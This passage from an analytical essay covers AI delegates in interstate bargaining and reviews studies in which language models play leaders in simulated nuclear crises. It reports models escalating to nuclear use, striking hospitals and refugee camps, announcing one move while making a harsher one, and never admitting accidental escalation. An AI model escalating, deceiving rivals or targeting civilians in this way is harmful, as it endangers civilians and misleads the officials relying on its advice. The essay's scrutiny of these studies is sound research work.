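Patell and Guest prefer a deposit that the United States would lose only if it broke its word. If an independent third party held assets worth more than 3, A would no longer gain by breaking the promise. But A could wait until it got the assets back and then attack, or use its new strength to seize them. One suggested solution is to keep a large number of AI chips in a foreign country indefinitely. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. It remains unclear how many chips would be enough.

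A more ambitious approach would remove the option to attack. Developers could build AI systems that refused to help dominate another country, whoever gave the order, or the armed forces could rely on weapons that fired only after an enemy attack. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. To trust the restriction, a rival would also have to rule out secret data centres running other systems, and new systems trained without it. A weapon that fires only in self-defence has to recognise an attack, and both its owner and its enemy would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be easier to build and check, because it would only need to detect its own location.

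Another possibility is an automatic punishment, such as cutting the power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. Similarly, under the nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions returned if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A machine that punished automatically could do great damage after a false alarm, and a rival might forge evidence to trigger the punishment.

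Patell and Guest admit that these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was sure of both American dominance and American hostility. But a real rival would probably be unsure of both, so an imperfect promise can be enough. In the oil field example, suppose A gives B the whole yield of the first period and promises 0.3 per period after that. B prefers peace if it thinks the chance that A will both grow strong and break its promise is below about 26 per cent. If B already doubts that A will grow so strong, A needs to do much less to reassure it.

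This seems to me the most useful part of their argument, because it means several weak measures together might prevent a war that none could prevent alone. The measures could also backfire. For example, if the United States announced special rules for AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that the United States was close to having them.

### Programs that read each other

In the models so far, one state binds itself and the other responds. Two delegates could instead each promise to cooperate only if the other would. In the mobilisation game from the previous section, two loyal systems fought even though both states would have gained if the systems had waited.

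Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes his program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In our game, it waits if it faces a copy of itself and otherwise mobilises. If both states submit this program, both wait. If A instead submits a program that always mobilises, B's program detects the difference and mobilises too, so A gets 0.5 instead of 0.6. Neither state gains by changing its program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

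The result depends on two demanding assumptions: each program can see the other's real code, and neither state can replace its program afterwards. The copying rule is also fragile, because two programs that behave identically will fight if one contains an extra comma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more robust program that cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. Earlier researchers proved that two copies of such a program cooperate if each can search through long enough proofs, even though the reasoning sounds circular.

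Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that see only part of each other's code, which is closer to what governments could expect. A rival might be able to question a model without seeing how it works, or might know only which company made it. In their experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the mobilisation game, greater transparency allowed more cooperation. If the programs know nothing about each other, they are playing the original game, and both defect.

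Even perfect transparency would not determine which deal the states make. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes Tennenholtz's more general result that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself. In our example, these outcomes include every division in the bargaining range from 0.5 to 0.7, if the programs can randomise together. Two programs that always mobilise also remain an equilibrium. The governments would have to agree on which programs to submit, and A would prefer a pair that gave it 0.7.

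### Disclosing secrets only to a safe recipient

Private information also causes problems for conditional promises, because a state may be unable to prove its strength without helping its enemy, as Japan was in 1904. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI delegates could solve this by revealing a secret only to a delegate that had committed not to exploit it.

In one example, a country may be weak or strong and has a vulnerable point in one of two places. If it lets inspectors check its strength, they will also discover where the vulnerable point is. The other country would not launch a surprise attack if it had to guess the location, but it would if it knew. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection even though this leads to war.

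In the running example, suppose A is about to demand 0.9 because it thinks B is probably weak. B is in fact tough and would fight, leaving A with 0.5 and B with 0.3. If B could prove that it was tough, they might agree on 0.65 for A, and both would be better off. But the proof would also reveal a gap in B's air defences. B would gain 0.05 from the deal but lose 0.15 if A attacked the gap, so it withholds the proof. A pair of binding delegates could avoid the fight. B's delegate would reveal the proof only if A's delegate was committed to accepting 0.65 and leaving the gap alone.

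DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such delegates can achieve any feasible outcome that each player prefers to being punished by the others, including every efficient one. The proof assumes that the players start from the same beliefs and cannot fake what they disclose. It also assumes that each delegate can see the others' commitments and decide whether to reveal its secrets based on them. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the result as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve and say that current systems do not have these abilities. Governments would find it easier to hide the gap from A's delegate than to make sure that A's officials never learned of it afterwards.

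*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes a more basic obstacle, that revealing a system's strategy or source code may be impractical. A government that let a rival inspect its negotiating system would show the rival how to get the best deal out of that system. Verification under treaties, discussed in later sections, faces a similar problem.

### Making the failure less costly

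Delegates that cannot agree on the right deal might still agree on something better than war. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea as the safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. It is safe if this is guaranteed no matter how the delegates would have played the original game, so nobody has to predict how the negotiation would end.

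*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains why prediction is hard. Suppose you can let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. You may not know which they would prefer, because you do not know who would swerve. A safe improvement avoids the need to predict this by linking each possible outcome of the old game to an outcome of the new one that is at least as good for both.

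In the running example, A and B could also instruct their delegates to negotiate exactly as before but, if the talks would end in war, to divide the prize 0.6 to 0.4 instead. If A's delegate demands 0.65 and B's demands 0.45, A gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the delegates would have reached a deal anyway, nothing changes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls a similar procedure renegotiation, in which programs that recognise each other replace an outcome that is bad for both with a better one.

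The important assumption is that the delegates play "exactly as before". Suppose B's side would have backed down in the original game and A would have got 0.65. If B's delegate knows that a failed negotiation now ends in a 0.6 to 0.4 split, it has no reason to back down, and A ends up with 0.6, which is less than it would have got without the instruction. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) rules this out with a formal assumption that delegates play two games with the same structure in the same way. To satisfy that assumption here, the delegates would have to treat the new split as if it were still a war.

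A designer might be able to train an AI delegate to do this, though it would be hard to ask of a human ambassador. But the states also need to know that both delegates have this instruction and that the loser will honour the result. Powell's lottery over an indivisible prize has the same weakness.

### Can an adviser commit its principal?

These mechanisms all need a system that can negotiate or act without being overruled. An adviser that only informs or recommends does not commit its state to anything. If A's adviser recommends refusing anything below 0.65 and B offers 0.6, A's leader can ignore the advice and accept, and B knows it.

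The advice can still bind a leader a little if it becomes public. Suppose A's opposition would impose a political penalty worth 0.1 on the leader for accepting less than the system recommended. The leader would then refuse anything below 0.6, because a smaller share minus the penalty would be worth less than war. This works like the delegate with a minimum demand, but more weakly, and it carries the same danger. If B's leader faces the same penalty for accepting less than a recommended 0.45, B will insist on at least 0.4, and the only deal left gives A 0.6. Any larger penalty on either side would eliminate that deal. A government might therefore want to keep its system's recommended minimum secret, even if publishing it would improve its bargaining position against a rival that had no such system.

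A rival also cannot easily confirm what system a government is using. A's foreign ministry might show B's diplomats a model that rarely concedes, then use a more flexible one in the talks, or the same model with different instructions. A could also update a rigid model the day after demonstrating it. Horowitz makes the related point that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. Katz's argument implies that A gains little in bargaining from a commitment B cannot observe.

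But secrecy and the power to overrule an adviser both protect against war with a state that turns out to have a rigid system. A leader with the power to overrule can still avoid that war by rejecting the adviser's demand. For most governments, this freedom is probably worth more than the 0.05 that A gained at the start.

### When there is no time to overrule the machine

The freedom to overrule a system is useful only if leaders have time to use it. Many analysts worry that AI will speed up conventional war so much that a government could fear losing before its leaders had decided what to do with their nuclear weapons. Horowitz writes that this fear could lead a state to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, or to authorise commanders in advance to launch without further orders. Leaders under time pressure also rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

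In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. An automated launch system might have fired in response to the same report. A warning system that used machine learning would have to be trained mostly on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones, and an officer who trusted it too much might pass on a false alarm as a real attack.

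The opposite view is that speed can give leaders more time. If missiles take 20 minutes to arrive and sensors need 8 minutes to identify them, a leader has 12 minutes to decide. AI that identified them in 2 minutes would leave 18. Horowitz adds that armed forces want reliable weapons and close control over them, and that tired or frightened people make mistakes that machines could help prevent. He also doubts that AI will soon make it easy to destroy a rival's mobile missiles or submarines. A missile launcher that has been found can still move before the attacker's weapons arrive.

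Both views can be right, because faster warning gives a leader who keeps the final decision more time to make it, while faster attacks leave less. If the missiles in the example arrived in 10 minutes, even the better warning system would leave only 8 minutes, fewer than the leader originally had.

Horowitz argues that a state's choice whether to automate depends mainly on how confident it is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that trusts its submarines to survive can wait for a person to check the warning, while one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to automate. He names North Korea and Pakistan as states that may be tempted. He expects the danger to be greatest while the technology is new and people trust it too much. The danger should fall as they gain experience, though after some accidents they may trust the technology too little.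 He acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this, because states have barely begun to use AI in their nuclear forces.

Automation that a state adopts out of fear is also a poor bargaining tool. Schelling's black box deters an enemy that knows what will trigger it, but a vulnerable state has good reason to hide the details of its launch system, because an enemy might use them to disable it. A state that keeps them secret risks an accidental war and gains little of the credibility that would make the threat useful.

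## Simulated crises in which language models play the leaders

A ministry that buys an AI system needs to know what that system will recommend in a crisis, whereas game theory can show what a rational adviser would recommend. Researchers have tried to find out by putting language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary states and recording the moves they choose. Most of these studies use some form of escalation ladder, a ranked list of crisis moves from concession to all-out nuclear war.

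### The first simulations

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented nations through a 14-day crisis. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, from negotiations to nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict when. GPT-4-Base, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, escalated most. It was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind people prefer.

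The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. The later studies in this section have no human players, so they can show whether one model is more aggressive than another, but not whether either is more aggressive than a person would be.

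### A nuclear crisis played 21 times

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more detailed simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

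In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its rival's honesty, then predicted the rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time. They had 30 actions to choose from: eight concessions, a return to the positions before the crisis, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military moves, and ten nuclear ones. Payne gave each action a score that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

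The side that took the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

| Model | Games reaching limited nuclear use or higher | Games reaching a threat to cities or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
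|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins leave out the three games in which a model played itself.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, and League and Dawson both cite Payne's finding that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. Payne does report this, but he also gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". Although his appendices repeat neither figure, they show that the first includes any action scoring 450 or more. Limited nuclear use scores 450, but a threat to destroy the enemy's cities scores 850 and a final warning scores 950, and neither involves firing a weapon.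 Payne mentions three such threats that came before any nuclear use, so the number of games in which someone fired a weapon could be as low as 17 of 21, or 81 per cent. Even that rate is far above the human record, as no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

No model chose any of the eight concessions in the whole tournament, though models that were losing sometimes fought less hard. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

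Payne's rules gave the models little to bargain over, so this result is less alarming for diplomacy than it looks, even though most settlements require someone to concede something. A nuclear strike in his game wears down both sides' forces but, unlike war in the running example, leaves the whole prize intact. Every point of territory that one side gains is a point the other loses. Unless both sides launch all-out attacks in the same turn, fighting never leaves them with less to share, so no deal could make both better off.

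### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without one, its highest action in each game had a median score of 175, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight games. In one of those wins, the two sides were competing for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

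Rival models had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2. In another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats and predicted that it would launch a conventional attack. That same turn, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes. A government that tested an AI adviser only in scenarios without time pressure could also wrongly expect restraint from its own system.

Payne cannot be sure that the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power. In one game with a deadline, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime and "all options must be considered". Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline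 mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds. The cleanest test would be to run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule raised its choice. Once it had picked the final warning, one rung below all-out war. The other time it had picked a campaign of tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule raised that choice by three rungs, the most it allows. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

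Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the rival about them, but no model said that an escalation had been a mistake, and the rivals treated accidents as deliberate. An adviser with this habit would fail to suggest one of the easiest ways to stop an unwanted war. A human rival might not believe the admission, though, since a state that had escalated on purpose would also have reason to call it a mistake.

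Payne sees support for Schelling's ideas about commitment in the way the models discussed credibility. The game tested those ideas only weakly, because a model could not commit itself irrevocably to a move and could always announce one move and make another. Claude did this more often at higher levels of escalation, where it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. At low levels, its action matched its signal 84 per cent of the time. Across the tournament, the models made 285 conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn only 27 per cent of the time.

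Twenty-one games is a small sample, and some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Payne reports in the main text that rivals backed down after 18 per cent of actions at or above limited nuclear use, but gives the figure as 14 per cent in an appendix. The broad differences between models are large enough to hold despite such discrepancies, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

### Asking one question many times

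Each move in a long game depends on everything before it, so it is hard to tell why a model chose to fight. Other researchers have instead asked models single questions many times, varying the details.

The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD) benchmark of 2025 tests language models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Elbaum and Panter report that it showed large differences among seven models. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom.

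*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) examines which considerations push a model towards war. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played a leader deciding whether to intervene militarily in another country, and answered on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). The five scenarios resembled recent conflicts, and each included seven details, such as the chance of victory and the expected number of deaths, with two possible values per detail. Combining these gave 640 versions of the question, and the model answered each version 100 times.

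The average answer was about 35. High public support for the war raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Each of the war's negative consequences lowered it by much less, typically 5 to 10 points. Of these, international condemnation had the largest effect and civilian deaths in the invaded country had the smallest.

These comparisons depend on the values Chupilkin chose. The chance of victory was either at most 30 per cent or at least 70 per cent, and expected deaths among the invader's soldiers were either at most 1,000 or at least 10,000. A version with 200,000 deaths might have produced a different ranking. The question also leaves out what the other country would concede to avoid a war. A high chance of victory can be a reason to demand a larger share, but a model that can only choose whether to invade cannot recommend that.

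Chupilkin then put the questions to four more models, whose averages ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That Claude model had looked restrained compared with Llama in the CFPD benchmark, so a government should be wary of choosing a "peaceful" adviser based on one test.

### Recommendations to nuclear states

Jensen and colleagues come closest to testing advice, because they asked models to recommend a course of action for a named state. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. Changing the state and adding sentences to the text produced 9,514 questions. Eight American and Chinese models answered each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

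Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. GLM-4.7 chose one of these two options most often, in 23 per cent of answers, and ERNIE 4.5 least often, in 8 per cent. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the difference.

Which state a model advised affected its answers more than the wording did. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points. States have different forces and doctrines, and good advice would reflect them, so Jensen and colleagues are right not to call the gap a bias. In a smaller sample,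 a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

In this test, models chose nuclear options least often for the United States, yet in the CFPD benchmark it was one of the two states for which models were most aggressive. One possible reason is that a country with powerful conventional forces can be aggressive without nuclear threats, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

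The models' answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear one in another. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this figure was 42 per cent. An official who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and would not know that asking again might produce the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though only in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

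A model's behaviour in a crisis also does little to predict its advice on arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, yet it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini, which recommended no escalation more often than any other model, advised against cooperating on arms control 69 per cent of the time. Every model almost always advised against building nuclear weapons in the first place.

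### Changing the menu and the instructions

Two studies have adapted the simulation that Rivera and colleagues built. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) moves it to an air war and adds civilian targets. Six anonymous nations, all run by the same model, chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on military bases, a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations of 14 turns.

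All three models attacked civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. These were a small share of the 252 actions each simulation allowed, but even one would be a grave crime. The models also accepted more harm as the war went on. Expected casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall based these estimates on a few past attacks and uses them only to compare models.

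A competent military staff would remove a hospital from the target list before a commander saw it. Drinkall's result is therefore most worrying when a system writes the list itself, or when officials use the system so quickly that nobody checks the list.

Elbaum and Panter kept the original menu and changed the instructions. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model, partly because its developer had done little to train it against harmful output. On a scale where a peaceful action counts as −2 and a nuclear attack as 60, the nations it controlled had an average escalation score of 6.37. Elbaum and Panter then tried to lower the score with methods that need no technical skill.

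| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in the model's choice of words | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking it to weigh its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of about 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since users can control much of the problem.

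The evidence for this is thin so far, since it comes from one small model and ten runs of each version. The nations still escalated over the 14 days under every version. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. A state can always lower its escalation score by giving way. In the running example, an adviser that told A to accept 0.3 of the prize would score low on escalation, although A could expect 0.5 from war. And if fewer than 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation, a hawkish official could presumably increase it with a similarly short addition.

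### Where the escalation comes from

Payne mostly looks for the cause in the models themselves. He suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, because people who rate answers tend to reward diplomatic language. On this view, training gave the model a high threshold for escalation that the threat of certain defeat could overcome, which would explain both its passivity in open-ended games and its behaviour at the deadline. Payne admits that he cannot prove this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. The idea fits GPT-4-Base, which had no RLHF and escalated most in the early simulation. Panda and Reddie call Payne's hypothesis reasonable but describe it as an explanation of why RLHF makes models escalate, which is nearly the reverse of what he proposed.

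Panda and Reddie offer the text that models learn from as a plausible explanation, but they do not test it. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use or how to live with a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private meetings that never enter the training data. A model could therefore learn the exaggerated threats without learning that they are exaggerated.

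A language model in a nuclear crisis might repeat what is in strategy books instead of responding to its situation. League and Dawson saw possible evidence of this when they simulated the Napoleonic Wars. The model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, so it seems to have been repeating history.

But League and Dawson suspect that the rules of the game cause most of the escalation. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border and let AI players set their own goals and write their own moves. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red got new tactical nuclear weapons, the states avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

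League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not name the model they used, so the difference in results might be partly due to luck or a restrained model. Unlike their game, Payne's scenarios also gave the leaders something to win and made them choose from a list of options. League and Dawson say they do not know which of these two differences mattered.

They propose an experiment that would separate the two. Researchers would take one fixed version of one model and one crisis, and run every combination of goals and menus a few hundred times in total. The existing results fill three of the four combinations, though with different models and scenarios:

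| | Players set their own goals | The game gives players a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | League and Dawson: no war | League and Dawson: nuclear use |
| Players choose from a menu | No result yet | Payne: frequent nuclear use |

If the model escalated only when it had the goal of winning, that goal would be responsible. If it escalated whenever it had a menu, the menu would be responsible, perhaps because a list with ten nuclear options implies that leaders are expected to use them. If it escalated in all four combinations, the model itself would probably be the cause. The experiment still could not distinguish Payne's explanation from Panda and Reddie's, because any one model has both its training text and its later tuning. Researchers would need to compare copies of a model that differ only in training text or only in tuning.

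A comparison of published results suggests that the set-up of the game accounts for a good deal of the nuclear use. GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the nuclear benchmark, where every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. If GPT-5.2 had a 2 per cent chance of using them on each turn, it would have done so in about 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, which is about the average in Payne's tournament. Payne's figure for GPT-5.2 is 64 per cent, and 100 per cent with a deadline. The comparison is rough, because Payne's figure may include some threats and a long crisis can get worse with every turn.

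Most likely, models differ in how readily they escalate, but goals, deadlines and menus of options can outweigh those differences. In Payne's alliance scenario, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. These are single games, but both had the same rules, so the rules cannot easily explain the different outcomes.

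### From playing a leader to advising one

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models show how models behave but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson accept this but think the behaviour of models is worth studying for its own sake, because teams of people and AI systems may make future decisions. A government considering an AI adviser wants to know how the model behaves, but in these games the model plays a leader, which is a different task from advising one.

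A simulated leader's choice takes effect at once, whereas an official has to accept an adviser's recommendation first. Experiments with people are needed to show whether officials would reject a reckless one. A model playing a leader also has a character to portray. Payne's instructions described the leader of one state as unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk, and even Claude referred to its "unpredictable reputation" when it played this role. Each model played both leaders, and Payne found that the differences between models persisted. But the overall level of escalation in his games may be higher than in real advice, because a foreign ministry would be unlikely to tell its adviser to think like an erratic leader.

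A good adviser can also propose a deal that nobody has thought of, which a fixed list of options prevents. Jensen and colleagues reran a few of their questions and let the models reject every option. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Such offers are central to bargaining between states, so a test that excludes them may understate how useful a model is to a diplomat.

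In automated wargames, a model advises by playing a leader. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American military project that began in 2025 and is meant to draft operational plans and test them in such wargames. In such a system, one model plays the enemy, and its moves become the forecast. If state A's staff used a model that never conceded, as in Payne's games, they would forecast that state B never concedes. When A is deciding how much to demand and cannot tell whether B is tough or weak, this mistake is fairly safe, because A will ask for 0.7 of the prize rather than 0.9. But if A fears that B may attack first, the same forecast could persuade A to attack before B does. Payne wants governments to use simulations for policy, but only after researchers have established where the models reason as people do and where they do not.

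All these results also come from particular model versions, and newer ones have replaced most of them. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and Chupilkin's main results come from GPT-4o mini. Anthropic had already replaced Claude Sonnet 4 when Payne published, and OpenAI and Google have since moved beyond GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The newer models could be more or less restrained, and these studies give no reliable way to predict which.

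But governments do not always use the newest model. Drinkall's list of American military systems includes Scale AI's version of Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which was cleared for classified work in January 2025. League and Dawson point out that a laboratory that keeps its own copy of a model, for security or to stop the supplier from changing it during a study, gives up access to the most advanced models. A ministry would therefore have to test the exact version it uses, with its own instructions and documents, and test it again after every update.

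## Experiments with people who receive AI advice or face automated threats

Testing a model shows what it recommends, but not whether officials will follow the advice or how a rival will react to a government that relies on machines. Researchers have studied both questions with members of the public, military cadets, members of parliament and national security experts. The largest experiments on advice ask people to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, a much simpler task than diplomacy.

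### Identifying aircraft with a machine's help

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy's. Participants learned which features to look for and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten timed rounds, they then had 7 or 10 seconds to study an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly obscured.

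In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of these rounds. Human teammates persuaded people more often than AI ones when both had been tested extensively, but less often when both were still in testing.

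People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into an index from 0 to 1. They estimate that people at the bottom of the index changed their answers after 20 per cent of AI recommendations, people in the middle after 25 per cent, and people at the top after 16 per cent. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. On this account, complete novices distrust AI, beginners rely on it too much, and experts know when to check it.

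The estimate for experts is weak because the sample contained few of them. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The recommendation was as likely to be right as wrong, so whether participants' changes were corrections is more informative than how often they changed their answers. Among participants who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made after AI advice were corrections for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot.

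Self-confidence also affected how often participants changed their answers. Those who got every practice round wrong did so after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Whether the algorithm had been tested made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, but people with above-average trust followed a tested algorithm noticeably more often than an untested one. A ministry that publishes its AI adviser's test results may therefore persuade mainly officials who already trust AI.

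### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with the 702 people in the earlier public sample aged 25 or younger who had attended university. They counted automation bias whenever someone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in one of the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. This happened in 3.9 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 9.0 per cent of the public's. They estimate that when the AI was wrong, about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public followed it.

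The cadets also sensibly gave more weight to whether a source had been well tested than to whether it was human, which hardly affected them. They changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent of those from a source still in testing. The young members of the public made almost no distinction between tested and untested sources. The summary tables in the same paper give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the contrast between groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

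Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds correct against the public's 52 per cent. Adjusting statistically for both factors did not remove the difference. Neither factor predicted who followed bad advice, which does not fit well with the idea that knowledge of AI protects people, although the adjustment could have missed a curved relationship like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. The public sample also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and people who go to West Point may have been harder to mislead from the start.

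Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion, by rejecting correct AI advice, in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably far too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and changed nothing would then count as having rejected good advice. The analysis contains 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 we would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions.

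As a rough estimate, if the cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, they accepted at least about half of the corrections they needed and about a tenth of the false ones. That would show fairly good judgement and much less aversion to algorithms than the published figure suggests.

### Trusting a machine too much and too little

Automation bias and algorithm aversion can appear in the same organisation, and even in the same person, because trust depends on the situation. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. An error in an automated aid and an organisational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings both contributed. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification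 of the plane as civilian.

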